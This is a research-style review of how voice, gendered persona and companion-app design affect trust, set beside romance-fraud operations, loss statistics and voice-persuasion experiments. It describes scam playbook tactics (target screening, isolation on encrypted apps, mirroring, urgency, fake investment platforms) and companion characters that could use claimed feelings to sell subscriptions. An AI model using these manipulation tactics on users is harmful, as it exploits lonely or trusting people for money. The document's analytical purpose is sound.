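# Voice, gendered persona and trust exploitation in companion AI

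## What companion AI is, and how trust in it is measured

Companion AI is software that talks with a person in the role of a friend, partner, mentor or confidant. In most current products, a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, writes the replies, and many products also speak them aloud. The character has a name and usually a gender, and may also have an age, a job, a home town and professed feelings. The company or the user chose each of these traits. Fraud investigators, psychologists and regulators have asked whether such choices make people easier to manipulate, and which people, but they have gathered very different kinds of evidence.

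### Companion apps and voice assistants

A companion app offers its AI character as a friend, partner or confidant, and not only as a tool. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) similarly notes that all conversational AI imitates human talk, but defines a companion by the social tie it offers, which may be a friendship, a mentorship, a family bond or a romance. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, listed more than 130 apps and studied five of the most widely used: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. Replika gives each user a single character, an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. HiWaifu and Linky work more like marketplaces, where people browse characters that other users have made. The number of active apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to a count that Rauh and colleagues cite.

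A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant, is software that takes spoken requests and answers aloud on a phone, speaker or other device. People mostly use voice assistants for small tasks, but in a 2017 survey cited in Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*, 41% of users felt that their voice-activated speaker was like another person or a friend.

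Whether someone has an AI companion depends on more than which product they use. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8% of the chatbot users surveyed picked companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" in free-text descriptions of the relationship. Some of that was role-play, but a study that counts only people who say they use a chatbot for companionship will still miss many who have come to see it as a companion.

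California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls this slightly broader than New York's definition, which also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain user history or start a conversation unprompted. The California text, which GovBuddy reproduces, excludes customer-service bots and some stand-alone speakers that take voice commands, so it may not cover someone who talks to a speaker for company.

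### How a product gets its voice and persona

The easiest voice design to picture is a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, an LLM writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud in a synthetic voice. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes this chain and two other designs. One uses a single model that takes in and produces sound. The other pairs a live model, which can listen while it speaks, with a separate system that does the reasoning.

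In an experiment with the chain, a researcher can change the voice without changing the words, so any change in the listener's trust must come from the voice. With a single speech model, one instruction may change both the wording and the delivery, making it harder to tell which affected trust. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) illustrates the problem by pairing its sample instruction for faster speech with an instruction not to change the content of the reply.

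Before the conversation starts, the developer supplies instructions in ordinary written English for how the model should speak. One sample asks for a "friendly, calm and approachable" assistant with a warm and confident tone. Another sets a Québécois accent, and a third tells the model to begin a reply very happy, turn sad midway and finish very angry. A developer can now shape much of the model's prosody (the pitch, pace, stress and intonation of its speech) by typing a sentence. The developer chooses the voice itself separately. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reviews earlier studies that found listeners hear gender, age and ethnicity even in synthetic voices.

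The last component is memory. The product stores facts about the user and uses them in later conversations, so the character can ask how a job interview went. Replika gives new users a long survey about what they want and their mental health. Paradot gives each character a job, a city, tastes, an age, a voice and a photo gallery. Together, these make up the persona, which is the name, gender, age, backstory, manner and claimed feelings that a system presents.

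Users and companies share control over a companion app's persona. Users can often set a character's gender, looks, age and history, but the company decides which options exist, which cost money, what the default is, and what hidden instructions the model receives. A finding that "female voices" or "warm personas" raise trust may therefore reflect users' taste or the company's design, and the two call for different responses.

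### Social habits and talking machines

Users of these products generally know that the character is made up. The standard explanation of why it might influence them anyway comes from Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University in the 1990s. They argued that people automatically apply the social rules they use with other people to machines, even while they deny doing so, and called this idea "computers are social actors".

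Their best-known experiment, published in 1994, examined whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer presented students with 20 facts about American life, tested them with 12 questions, then displayed their scores and praised its own teaching. Every student saw the same facts and got the same score. Some then rated the computer's performance on the machine they had just used, and others on an identical machine in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, much as people tend to be kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. The researchers had deliberately given the computer no voice or face, and its text avoided the word "I". Nass's group found the same pattern with a computer that spoke.

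The 1994 comparison had ten students in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-only version with 132 people in the Netherlands and found no difference, with both scores at 5.7. She suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once it is familiar. She adds that participants may instead have been polite to both computers because people now assume all computers share data.

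The failed replication seriously weakens the strong claim that everyone responds socially to every machine at all times. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that people respond socially to a product with a voice, a name and a memory, because the experiment deliberately left those features out. The original positive results are also hard to apply to companions. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that they typically came from single sessions with fixed-rule computers, whereas a companion adapts to its user and carries a history forward. The theory gives a reason to test whether a persona sways people, but it cannot replace the test.

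### How the default voice came to be a woman's

Nass and his colleagues also found that people applied gender stereotypes to a computer voice even when it had no face or name. By then, women had long worked as telephone operators, secretaries and receptionists, which set a precedent for giving helpful machines a woman's voice. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default* adds a technical reason: women's voices dominated much of the recorded speech available to early developers.

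Siri appeared in 2011, and Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant followed by 2016. All four launched with female-sounding default voices, and Brookings put their combined share of the US market for smartphone assistants at about 92%. Companies defended the choice by citing customer preference, though the research on this is mixed. Listeners often find women's natural speech more likeable, but a literature review in *Do Men Have No Need for “Feminist” Artificial Intelligence?* (Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara, 2022) found no consistent preference when the speech is synthetic.

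In 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published a report criticising companies for making voice assistants female by default. Its title, *I'd Blush If I Could*, was Siri's stock reply to a sexual insult. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* summarises UNESCO's argument that teams with hardly any women had built obedient female characters, and that this obedience "influences how people speak to female voices". UNESCO asked companies to end the female default and to program assistants to discourage abuse.

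Companies changed course, but unevenly. By 2020 Google was assigning its assistant's voice at random and labelling the options by colour, while Alexa's only general-purpose voice was still female-sounding. In July 2020 the Brookings researchers tried a set of insults on the four assistants and found firmer replies than a journalist had recorded in 2017. Apple dropped Siri's female default in the United States in 2021 (Zillman and Hinchliffe, 2021, *‘Siri, change your voice to a man’s’*).

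UNESCO's complaint is about how users learn to treat women, which is a different harm from users being manipulated. In an experiment by Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), for instance, participants exploited AI agents with a female label more than they exploited humans with the same label. With a companion app or a fake admirer, the worry is instead that a persona helps somebody exploit the user.

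### Fake strangers, cloned relatives and open companions

Discussions of AI and trust often run together cases that have little in common beyond the software.

A criminal may use AI to pose as a human stranger who does not exist. Romance fraud means taking money through a feigned romantic or close relationship, and the criminal builds affection before asking for anything. An LLM can write the messages and a synthetic voice can handle the calls, but criminals told the same lie before AI, that a real person is there and cares about the victim.

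A voice clone is a synthetic voice made to sound like a particular real person. A caller may clone the voice of someone the victim already knows, such as a grandson or an employer. The caller doesn't need to earn trust, because the victim already trusts that person. How warm or feminine the voice sounds hardly matters here, as long as it sounds like the person being imitated.

A company may steer its users through a companion that is openly artificial. Users know the companion is not human but can still grow attached to it. They may misjudge whether the character feels anything, what it can do, and whose interests its words serve. The company gains subscriptions, purchases, personal data or more hours of use.

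Companion AI that users know is artificial differs from scams that use AI to impersonate a person. A notice that reads "this is an AI" would expose a fake stranger or a cloned grandson, but it tells a Replika user nothing new. Police records of romance fraud show what skilled human liars can extract, but not whether a disclosed AI companion could extract the same. Some products blur the boundary. Linky sent the researchers' test account a stream of unsolicited messages, and Rauh and colleagues found no clear distinction between those from human users and those from AI characters.

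### Trust, compliance and manipulation

Most experiments in this field report "trust", a word that covers several measurements. Stated trust is the trust people report on a questionnaire. Compliance is doing what the speaker asks, such as buying, installing, paying or disclosing something. Manipulation is influence that serves the influencer and works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness instead of giving them reasons.

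Suppose a man rates his AI companion five out of five for trustworthiness but ignores every suggestion that he buy the premium plan. His neighbour rates hers two out of five, but pays for a year after the character writes that it will be lonely without her. He scores high on stated trust and low on compliance, and she scores the reverse. Only her case looks like manipulation, because the message appealed to her sympathy by claiming a feeling that there is no good reason to believe the software has. If she had paid because she wanted the longer plan and it was cheaper per month, she would have complied just as fully without being manipulated.

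Different questionnaire measures of trust can give different results, even within one study. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, 2,165 American adults put 20 preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated chatbot. Half the conditions showed the answers only as text, and the other half added a synthetic female voice reading the same text aloud. People who heard the voice saw the system as more human-like and rated its answers as more accurate, though not evenly across topics. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall. The voice also had no general effect on how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or on whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. Whether the experiment shows that voice increases trust therefore depends on which measure is used. It did not test compliance, because nobody had to act on an answer or stood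 to lose anything by doing so.

Audits of apps measure the design of the interface, not how users respond to it. Rauh and colleagues looked for "dark patterns", interface designs that distort a user's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended this. The audit therefore shows an attempt, or at least an opportunity, to exploit users, but not how many people it works on.

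Greater trust can do some good, as when a voice persuades an anxious patient to follow correct advice about medicines that they would otherwise ignore. It does harm when it exceeds what the system deserves, so that people accept wrong answers they would otherwise have questioned. The chatbot experiment gives some cause for concern because the voice raised ratings of accuracy even though the words were identical in both conditions. That result does not show whether the voice led people into error. To find out, a study would have to mix good advice with bad and test whether the voice made the bad advice harder to reject.

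Harm can also come from trust that the system has earned. A companion may give months of sensible advice on sleep and family quarrels, and the user may be right to rely on it for those subjects. If the company then has the character recommend a purchase, the user's trust carries over to a subject where the company has a financial interest. Researchers would not detect this change with a questionnaire about accuracy, but they could see it in what the user bought and whether the user would still have bought it knowing who profited.

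## Records of romance fraud: tactics, targets and losses

In romance fraud, a stranger listens for weeks to the victim's worries about work and family, then starts giving advice about money, which the victim follows. Researchers have learned a good deal about how this works by interviewing victims and the workers who wrote the messages.

The psychologist Monica Whitty did much to establish the idea that romance fraud runs in stages, interviewing victims of dating-site fraud for *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (2013). In her account, someone looking for a partner finds a profile that seems ideal, and the fraudster behind it builds a close relationship through frequent messages. The fraudster then asks for money, often for an invented emergency such as a hospital bill, and makes more requests if the victim pays. Some victims lose money again in a later fraud.

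Romance-baiting works in much the same way, but the criminal offers to help the victim invest. Someone who would refuse to send cash to a person they have never met may still put savings into what looks like their own account.

### Inside a romance-baiting operation

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of romance fraud from the criminals' side. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders and 5 victims, held between 2022 and 2025, and concentrates on scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs house their workers and control them through debt and threats of violence. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

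The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and for safety they took notes instead of recordings. The five victims all came from one Chinese support group. The interviews are good evidence of what managers ordered workers to do, but weaker evidence of which orders made a difference, since nobody compared targets who were treated differently.

A scam operation starts by messaging many strangers. A worker sends a text that looks like a wrong number, or sets up a dating or social media profile with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. Nearly 60% of people who lost money to romance scams in 2025 said the fraud started on social media, according to Global Dating Insights, a trade news site.

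In the first few conversations, the worker has to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue. It judges the target's wealth from their work, lifestyle and assets, and looks for signs that they will be easy to manipulate, such as loneliness, quick replies and little scepticism. Workers drop targets who have limited means, seldom answer, keep raising doubts or don't warm to the persona.

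This filtering makes it hard to tell from data on victims which people are easy to deceive. If many victims are lonely, loneliness may have made them more trusting, or the gangs may have spent their time on lonely people. The same problem applies to wealth. Researchers need other kinds of study to separate the two explanations.

Workers urge promising targets to switch to an encrypted messaging app, supposedly for privacy. The dating site or social network can then no longer detect the fraud, and the target's friends and family cannot see the relationship.

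Over the following weeks or months, the worker becomes part of the target's daily routine. Many of the worker's messages come from a playbook. A Malaysian trafficking survivor told the researchers that workers only had to copy and paste scripted dialogue, though trainers also taught them to give targets "emotional value" and to use the Enneagram personality test. The playbooks cover how to answer objections and keep a persona consistent, so a new recruit doesn't need experience or much charm.

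One survivor, who had worked in Myawaddy in Myanmar, played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, made small investments now and then and longed for love. The gang chose the beauty industry because most men would not ask about it in detail and it made her seem too well off to want their money. Her gender therefore helped conceal the fraud as well as attract targets. The interviews include no comparison with a male persona, so it is not possible to tell from them whether female personas bring in more money.

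In one Myanmar scam division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust through friendly conversation. The other 13% handled the final extraction of money, management, money laundering and technology. The researchers based these figures on insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing data confirmed by the division's human resources staff. They also apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but one division is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

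Once the target trusts the persona, the low-level worker must hand the conversation to a senior specialist. Insiders said the last stage is short but decisive, and a clumsy request could waste weeks of work. The specialist leads the victim to a fake investment platform. A Chinese survivor had heard that a copy of such a platform, with source code, cost a little over $200.

The victim sees early profits and can often withdraw some real money, which makes the platform look genuine. The specialist then presses the victim to invest more before the supposed opportunity passes. When the victim tries to withdraw the balance, the criminals invent fees, account freezes or system errors to extract more money. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

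### How the gangs use AI

From late 2024, the researchers also asked 34 insiders about AI. All 34 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 said they reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

Workers pasted rough drafts into an LLM and asked for a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They also used it to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and French, and to suggest replies based on a victim's chat history. A smaller share of the insiders described trials in which an LLM varied the opening messages or helped one worker talk to several victims at once.

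At least three-quarters of the 34 also reported synthetic media, a category that covers both face and voice tools. The researchers' main example is a brief video call in which the worker appears with the persona's face to reassure a target who has asked for proof. They give no comparable account of a synthetic voice and describe these scams as text-based, so the evidence is much better on invented characters and attention given in writing than on voice.

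Insiders knew of LLMs that automated the first contact, but not of any that ran the whole trust-building stage. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models. That comparison dates from 2025 at the latest and may not hold for long as models get cheaper. The same team ran a seven-day trial to test whether an LLM could win people's trust as well as a human operator.

### Where companion apps resemble the fraud

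Many of the playbook's tactics have a counterpart in a companion app. The two are often close in wording and far apart in purpose.

Frequent contact is an obvious example. Workers learn their targets' schedules, then message them throughout the day. A companion app may also write first, as Linky did, and a question about how the job interview went could feel much the same from either. But workers' time is expensive for a fraud gang, which aims to recover the cost by taking as much as it can and disappearing. An app company spends little on each message and usually earns more the longer the user stays. It therefore has a motive to keep people attached, and they can lose time and money on subscriptions as a result, but it has no reason to drop users who are poor or sceptical.

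Workers also mirror the target's interests and values, so if the target loves hiking, the persona does too. Companion characters adapt in a similar way through memory and settings, and LLMs tend to go along with a user's tone and opinions. But a companion user may have asked for a character who likes hiking, while a fraud victim thinks they have met someone who happens to share the interest.

In staged self-disclosure, the scam worker reveals invented troubles a little at a time, and the target confides in return. An AI companion with a backstory can also confess to a fear or a sad memory. A user who knows the character is made up can treat its past as fiction. The companion resembles the scam worker more closely when it claims to miss the user today, which the user may find harder to dismiss.

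Romance fraudsters and AI companions may flatter people in almost the same words. In the fraud playbook, personalised praise is meant to disarm suspicion before a request for money. A companion may praise the user because the developer instructed it to be warm, because of its training, or because the user chose an admiring partner. None of these reasons requires a plan to sell anything, but the praise could still make a later sales pitch harder to refuse.

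Isolation is a weaker parallel between romance fraud and companion AI. The fraudster moves the conversation to a private channel because a friend or a platform's safety team might expose the lie and stop the theft. A conversation with a companion is private from the start, and a user may come to prefer it to seeing friends. But the company doesn't need to hide the relationship to be paid, even if friends find out and disapprove.

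Romance scammers also make small early requests, such as a reminder to eat lunch, phrased as gentle commands that sound like concern, so that the target gets used to doing what the persona suggests. Companion apps give similar reminders, and some sell inexpensive extras such as clothes for the character. A reminder to eat is harmless if no further request builds on it, and a user who buys a virtual jacket sees the price and gets the jacket. The resemblance would matter more if the company had the character take advantage of that habit to promote something the user would otherwise turn down.

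In the last stage of the fraud, the specialist creates urgency by warning that an investment opportunity is about to close. An app company can also create urgency by putting a countdown on a discount or having a character plead with the user not to leave. These tactics all give people less time to think. But a subscription costs far less than someone's life savings, and the subscriber is paying a company that a bank or regulator can usually trace.

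These tactics work differently when the user knows the character is a machine. The investment advice makes sense only if a real person seems to have grown rich by following it, and promises of a future together also need a real person. Attention, flattery and mirroring may work without one, since people can enjoy being listened to by something they know is software. These three tactics are therefore the most concerning in an openly artificial companion.

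### What victims reported losing in 2025

The main US figures come from complaints to two agencies. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). People reported losing $929 million in 2025 to what the FBI calls confidence and romance fraud, up 38% from $672 million in 2024. People aged 60 or over reported $584 million of the 2025 losses, up 50% from $389 million the year before.

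| FBI category, 2025 | Complaints, all ages | Losses, all ages | Complaints, 60 and over | Losses, 60 and over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 10,188 | $584 million |
| Cryptocurrency investment fraud | 61,559 | $7.2 billion | 13,685 | $2.8 billion |
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | 201,266 | $7.7 billion |

Romance fraud accounts for about 7.5% of the nearly $8 billion that older Americans reported losing to internet crime of all kinds. That total, based on reports to the FBI, also includes losses from fake technical support and stolen personal data.

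The $929 million is also an imprecise measure of romance fraud. The FBI's category includes any feigned family, friendly or romantic relationship, such as calls from a supposed grandchild in trouble. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type. If a woman meets a man online and loses her savings on his fake trading site, an analyst may file the case under investment fraud, which leaves her loss out of the romance total.

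Much of the loss from romance-baiting is probably counted in the $7.2 billion for cryptocurrency investment fraud. Some is counted under romance, where complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $395 million. Adding the two categories would not give a total for romance-baiting, because some investment victims met the criminals through an advertisement or investment group, with no romance involved.

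The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, reports higher losses from romance scams. Its notice (2026) says losses rose 22% in 2025 to "$1.48 million", which must be a misprint for billion. Losses for the first nine months had already passed $1.16 billion, according to Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*. Axios' *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day* (2026) gives the same $1.16 billion as the total for the whole year.

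The FTC notice also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which is almost certainly the median. Dividing the nine-month total by its 55,604 complaints gives an average of about $20,900. The average is roughly ten times higher because a minority of victims lose very large sums.

The FBI and FTC totals should not be added together, because one loss may appear in both. The FTC's database also includes reports from law enforcement agencies and other contributors (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

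### Missing reports and unknown causes

Most fraud victims never make an official complaint. In testimony to Congress, the FTC cited a 2021 paper that found 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Victims of romance fraud may also keep quiet because they feel ashamed or still believe in the relationship.

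Multiplying the reported romance losses by about 20 would not properly correct for underreporting, because someone who has lost $100,000 may be much more likely to report it than someone who has lost $50, and large losses make up most of the money. People aged 60 or over reported losing about $3 billion to all kinds of fraud in the FTC's 2025 data. The agency estimates that their true losses were between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion, depending on the method. It acknowledges that "the scale of underreporting, particularly when losses are high, is not well understood" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

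Under-reporting also makes trends uncertain. Complaints of all kinds to the FBI from people aged 60 or over rose 37% in 2025. Criminals may have reached more people, or more victims may have learned where to complain. Only about 46% of fraud reports to the FTC included age, according to Rijo. The FBI records the person who files the complaint, so a daughter who reports her father's loss may enter her own age.

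Even a complete count would not show why people lost money. People aged 60 or over filed 44% of the FBI's romance complaints but reported 63% of the losses. Their average loss was about $57,000, compared with about $13,000 for people in their twenties. Older people may trust a scammer for longer, or they may simply have more to steal, since Novak notes that baby boomers hold about half of American wealth. If gangs screen for savings, the same pattern would appear even if people of every age were equally easy to fool.

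The role of AI is even harder to see in complaints. The FBI counted 626 romance complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $19 million, or about 2% of the romance total. Victims can mention AI only if they suspect it, and someone who received fluent messages from a worker using ChatGPT would have little reason to. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used it daily. The insiders' compounds are not typical of all romance fraud, but the contrast suggests that 2% greatly underestimates how often criminals use AI.

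Even a more accurate count of AI use would not show how much AI added to the losses. Before sending any money, a victim may have met a female persona, heard a pleasant voice on one call, received messages every morning and watched fake profits grow. The complaint records the amount lost, but it cannot show whether the victim would have paid without the call or if the persona had been a man.

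## Experiments on the sound of a voice

Experiments can isolate the effect of a voice, which fraud complaints cannot. But most take only minutes, and many end with participants giving a rating instead of making a decision, so they are better evidence that a voice can sway people than of how much it can harm them.

### What makes a voice sound trustworthy

Listeners judge a stranger's voice in well under a second, and psychologists have spent years looking for the acoustic features behind those judgments. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) reviews 24 studies published between 2012 and 2024, 14 on human speakers and 10 on talking machines.

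Most of the studies looked at pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, roughly 100 to 120 times a second in men and 200 to 240 in women. The reviewers call the findings on pitch alone inconclusive, and a count of the results in their summary table supports this. Of the 21 pitch studies, two measured the pitch of the participants' own replies. Of the other 19, seven found that listeners trusted higher voices more, four found that they trusted lower voices more, and seven found no reliable relation. The remaining study used men's voices, and listeners trusted a lower pitch more when the words were kind and a higher pitch more when the words were hostile.

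All four results favouring lower voices came from studies of human speakers, while five of the seven favouring higher voices came from studies of machines. People may want different things from a machine, but the machine studies also used different tasks, such as customer service and investing. In several of the machine studies, the higher voice was also faster or louder, so listeners may not have been responding to pitch.

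The reviewers found clearer patterns when they grouped the studies by setting. Listeners seemed to prefer a higher, faster voice for financial advice and a lower, slower, softer one for health advice. But each pattern rests on only two studies, so it would be risky for designers to rely on them.

The measures are another weakness. All 14 studies of human speakers asked listeners to rate voices or choose between them, whereas eight of the ten machine studies included a measure of behaviour. Only six of the 24 studies explicitly defined trust, and only one compared listeners over and under 60. The review therefore has almost no evidence on whether older people respond to different voices than younger people do, although older people report the largest losses to romance fraud.

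Intonation, the rise and fall of pitch within a phrase, may matter more than average pitch. In *The sound of trustworthiness*, Belin, Boehme and McAleer (2017) started with recordings of 32 men saying "hello", which listeners had already rated for trustworthiness. They blended the eight most trusted voices into one artificial voice and the eight least trusted into another. From these two they made nine versions, in equal steps from least to most trustworthy, with exaggerated versions at both ends. The most trustworthy "hello" started high, dipped in the middle and finished on a strong rise, while the least trustworthy stayed fairly flat.

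Five hundred people then rated how readily they would trust each speaker. The average rating rose almost in a straight line across the nine versions (correlation 0.99), by about one and a half standard deviations from end to end. That correlation was calculated from nine averages, each taken over 500 people, and individual listeners agreed much less. If the differences follow a normal distribution, Belin and colleagues' test comparing the two blended voices implies that roughly one listener in four did not rate the "trustworthy" blend higher.

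The experiment still shows that an engineer can make a voice seem more or less trustworthy by altering the sound of one word. It is unknown whether the impression would last into a second sentence, and listeners did not have to act on it. The nine versions also differed in more than intonation, so the rise at the end may not explain the whole effect.

*How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019) reports four experiments with human speakers that found evidence that people can also persuade others in longer speech by deliberately modulating their voices. Van Zant and Berger point out that listeners often notice and resist persuasive wording but may be less guarded about how someone says it.

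### Five speaking styles in Mandarin

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested whether an assistant could steer people by changing its tone. They recruited 36 people in China, 22 women and 14 men with an average age of 22.6, through chains of acquaintances. All participants heard synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin, from a commercial speech engine made by the Chinese company Xunfei.

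The researchers compared a neutral voice, modelled on ordinary commercial assistants, with five styles: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. Each style had a normal and an exaggerated version. In the shopping tasks, the voice recommended a product, urged the listener to buy, or discouraged returns and bad reviews. In the question-answering tasks, it promoted false statements about politics, the climate or health. Participants either clicked an option or moved a slider along a seven-point scale.

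The clicks produced the largest effects:

| Task | Voice style | Chose the target, neutral voice | Chose the target, altered voice | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping | Authoritative, exaggerated | 2.9% | 61.7% | 58.8 | 2,027.6% |
| Question-answering | Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% | 54.6 | 240.5% |
| Question-answering | Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% | 54.6 | 200.7% |
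| Question-answering | Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% | 21.1 | about 61% |

Zhang and colleagues report a 2,027.6% increase in their abstract. In the shopping task, 2.9% of people chose the target product when the neutral voice recommended it, compared with 61.7% when the authoritative voice did. The authoritative voice swayed nearly as many people in question-answering, but the relative increase was only 240.5% because far more people had already chosen the target answer with the neutral voice.

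The relative rise is very sensitive to individual choices because the baseline is so small. The 2.9% fits one choice out of 34, and the 61.7% fits 21 out of 34. If one more person had chosen the product in the neutral condition, the relative rise would have dropped from about 2,000% to 950%, even with the same result for the authoritative voice. The rise in percentage points would have dropped only from about 59 to 56, so it is a much better summary.

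On those counts, given sampling error, the true rate for the authoritative voice could be anywhere from about 45% to 76%. Even 45% is far above 2.9%, so chance is a poor explanation for the effect.

A more serious problem is that the researchers also adjusted the text slightly to suit each style, so that the speech would sound natural. Authoritative phrasing may have caused some of the effect that they attribute to an authoritative voice. Participants mostly said in interviews that tone had influenced them more than content, but people are not reliable judges of what swayed them.

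Participants also had to choose a product, and they were not spending their own money. Anything that broke a tie between products they did not care about could therefore change many clicks but lead to very few purchases. The low baseline suggests that the target product had little appeal, since people picking at random from even five options would choose it 20% of the time.

The effects on the slider ratings were smaller and sometimes reversed. An emotional voice at normal strength raised the intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76 out of 7, but exaggerating the emotion removed most of that gain. In question-answering, the friendly voice lowered trust in the false statement from 4.91 to 4.42, and the urgent voice lowered it from 4.78 to 3.85. One participant thought the friendly voice was too casual for the subject. Zhang and colleagues conclude that authoritative or urgent tones increase compliance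 in question-answering, but their ratings for the urgent voice suggest the opposite.

The style labels also don't correspond consistently to acoustic features. The researchers meant the friendly voice to be higher than the neutral one, yet at normal strength it averaged 225 hertz (vibrations per second), compared with 248 for the neutral voice. The experiment therefore tested a company's ready-made speaking styles and doesn't show that raising or lowering pitch will increase sales.

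When asked afterwards, participants identified the style of the voice 76.1% of the time. But they had treated the changes in the voice as normal for a shopping service or a news report, so recognising a sales voice evidently did not make them suspicious of it.

Zhang and colleagues found no general effect of age and took this as evidence that the technique works widely. But almost all their participants were in their early twenties, with a standard deviation of 1.8 years, so we can't infer from this result how retired people would respond.

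### Voices that resemble the listener

People tend to like others who resemble them, and this effect, which psychologists call similarity attraction, seems to extend to machines. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a voice agent with their own accent, whether or not it was the more expert one. Voice cloning lets a company go much further and answer customers in something close to their own voices.

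*Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,118 people from the United States and Canada. Participants phoned a free number and read out a consent statement, which gave the researchers enough speech to clone their voices. They then played one round of an investment game online against a software agent. Before deciding, some received a message, usually a promise to play fair. It came as text, in a standard male computer voice or in a clone of the participant's own voice.

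Eyal Zamir describes the payoffs in his review of the later journal version for the legal scholarship site Jotwell (2024). The participant could keep $1.25 or hand it over. The partner could then take $3.50 and leave the participant with nothing, or roll a die that gave the participant a five-in-six chance of $3.50. If the partner rolled, the participant would receive $2.92 on average, so handing over the money made sense for anyone who thought the partner was more than about 43% likely to roll.

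Overall, 75.4% of participants handed over the money. The rate reached 89.5% among those who heard their own cloned voice and knew that their partner was an AI. Across all participants, whether or not they were told this, the regression results imply rates of about 86% for the cloned voice and 79% for the standard voice. This gap of about seven points is much smaller than the differences in the Mandarin study, but it involves real money and is easier to believe.

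The standard voice was always male, so for women the clone changed the speaker's apparent gender as well as its likeness to them. Schanke and colleagues partly addressed this flaw in a follow-up that added randomly chosen voices. Participants were more likely to hand over the money when the voice was acoustically closer to their own. The team's journal article, *Digital Lyrebirds*, again found that clones raised trust, and that better-quality audio strengthened the effect.

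The software always rolled the die, so the participants who trusted it were right to. But they decided before they knew what it would do, so a dishonest program with the same voice and the same promise would presumably have collected just as much.

Telling people that their partner was an AI made no detectable difference. Zamir notes that nobody told them the voice was a copy of their own, and knowing this might have put them on guard. But in a field experiment at a Chinese lender, cited by Schanke and colleagues, customers who learned that the sales caller was a bot renewed their loans 79.7% less often. People may care more about who they are talking to when deciding whether to borrow than when playing a five-minute game for small sums.

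A voice may have this effect without being a copy. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research by the marketing scholar Kimberly Hyun on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume. Her team used voice-recognition software to compare the voices of entrepreneurs on the television show *Shark Tank* with those of the investors they pitched to. The team also measured how close the voices in more than 2,000 Kickstarter fundraising campaigns were to an average voice. In both settings, closer voices were associated with greater success. In four experiments with advertisements, participants trusted similar-sounding speakers more.

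The university's account goes beyond this evidence by extending the finding to voices that resemble people we know and trust. The research compared speakers only with the listener's own voice or an average one. The account also mentions over 7,000 *Shark Tank* pitches in 14 seasons, which is far more than the show could have broadcast, so the figure probably counts each pairing of an entrepreneur with an investor. For Kickstarter, it reports that the average-sounding voice raised the "success rate" by hundreds of dollars per contributor, but a rate is not an amount of money. It gives no effect sizes for the experiments, which are the part of the research best able to show cause.

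In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun explains that her team controlled for gender and pitch, and that no test voice exactly matched a participant's. She suspects that a closer copy could feel creepy, especially if customers found out that a company had done it on purpose. The people in Schanke's game did trust clones of their own voices, but those clones came from phone recordings and sounded rough, so they may have been similar enough to appeal to people but not close enough to disturb them.

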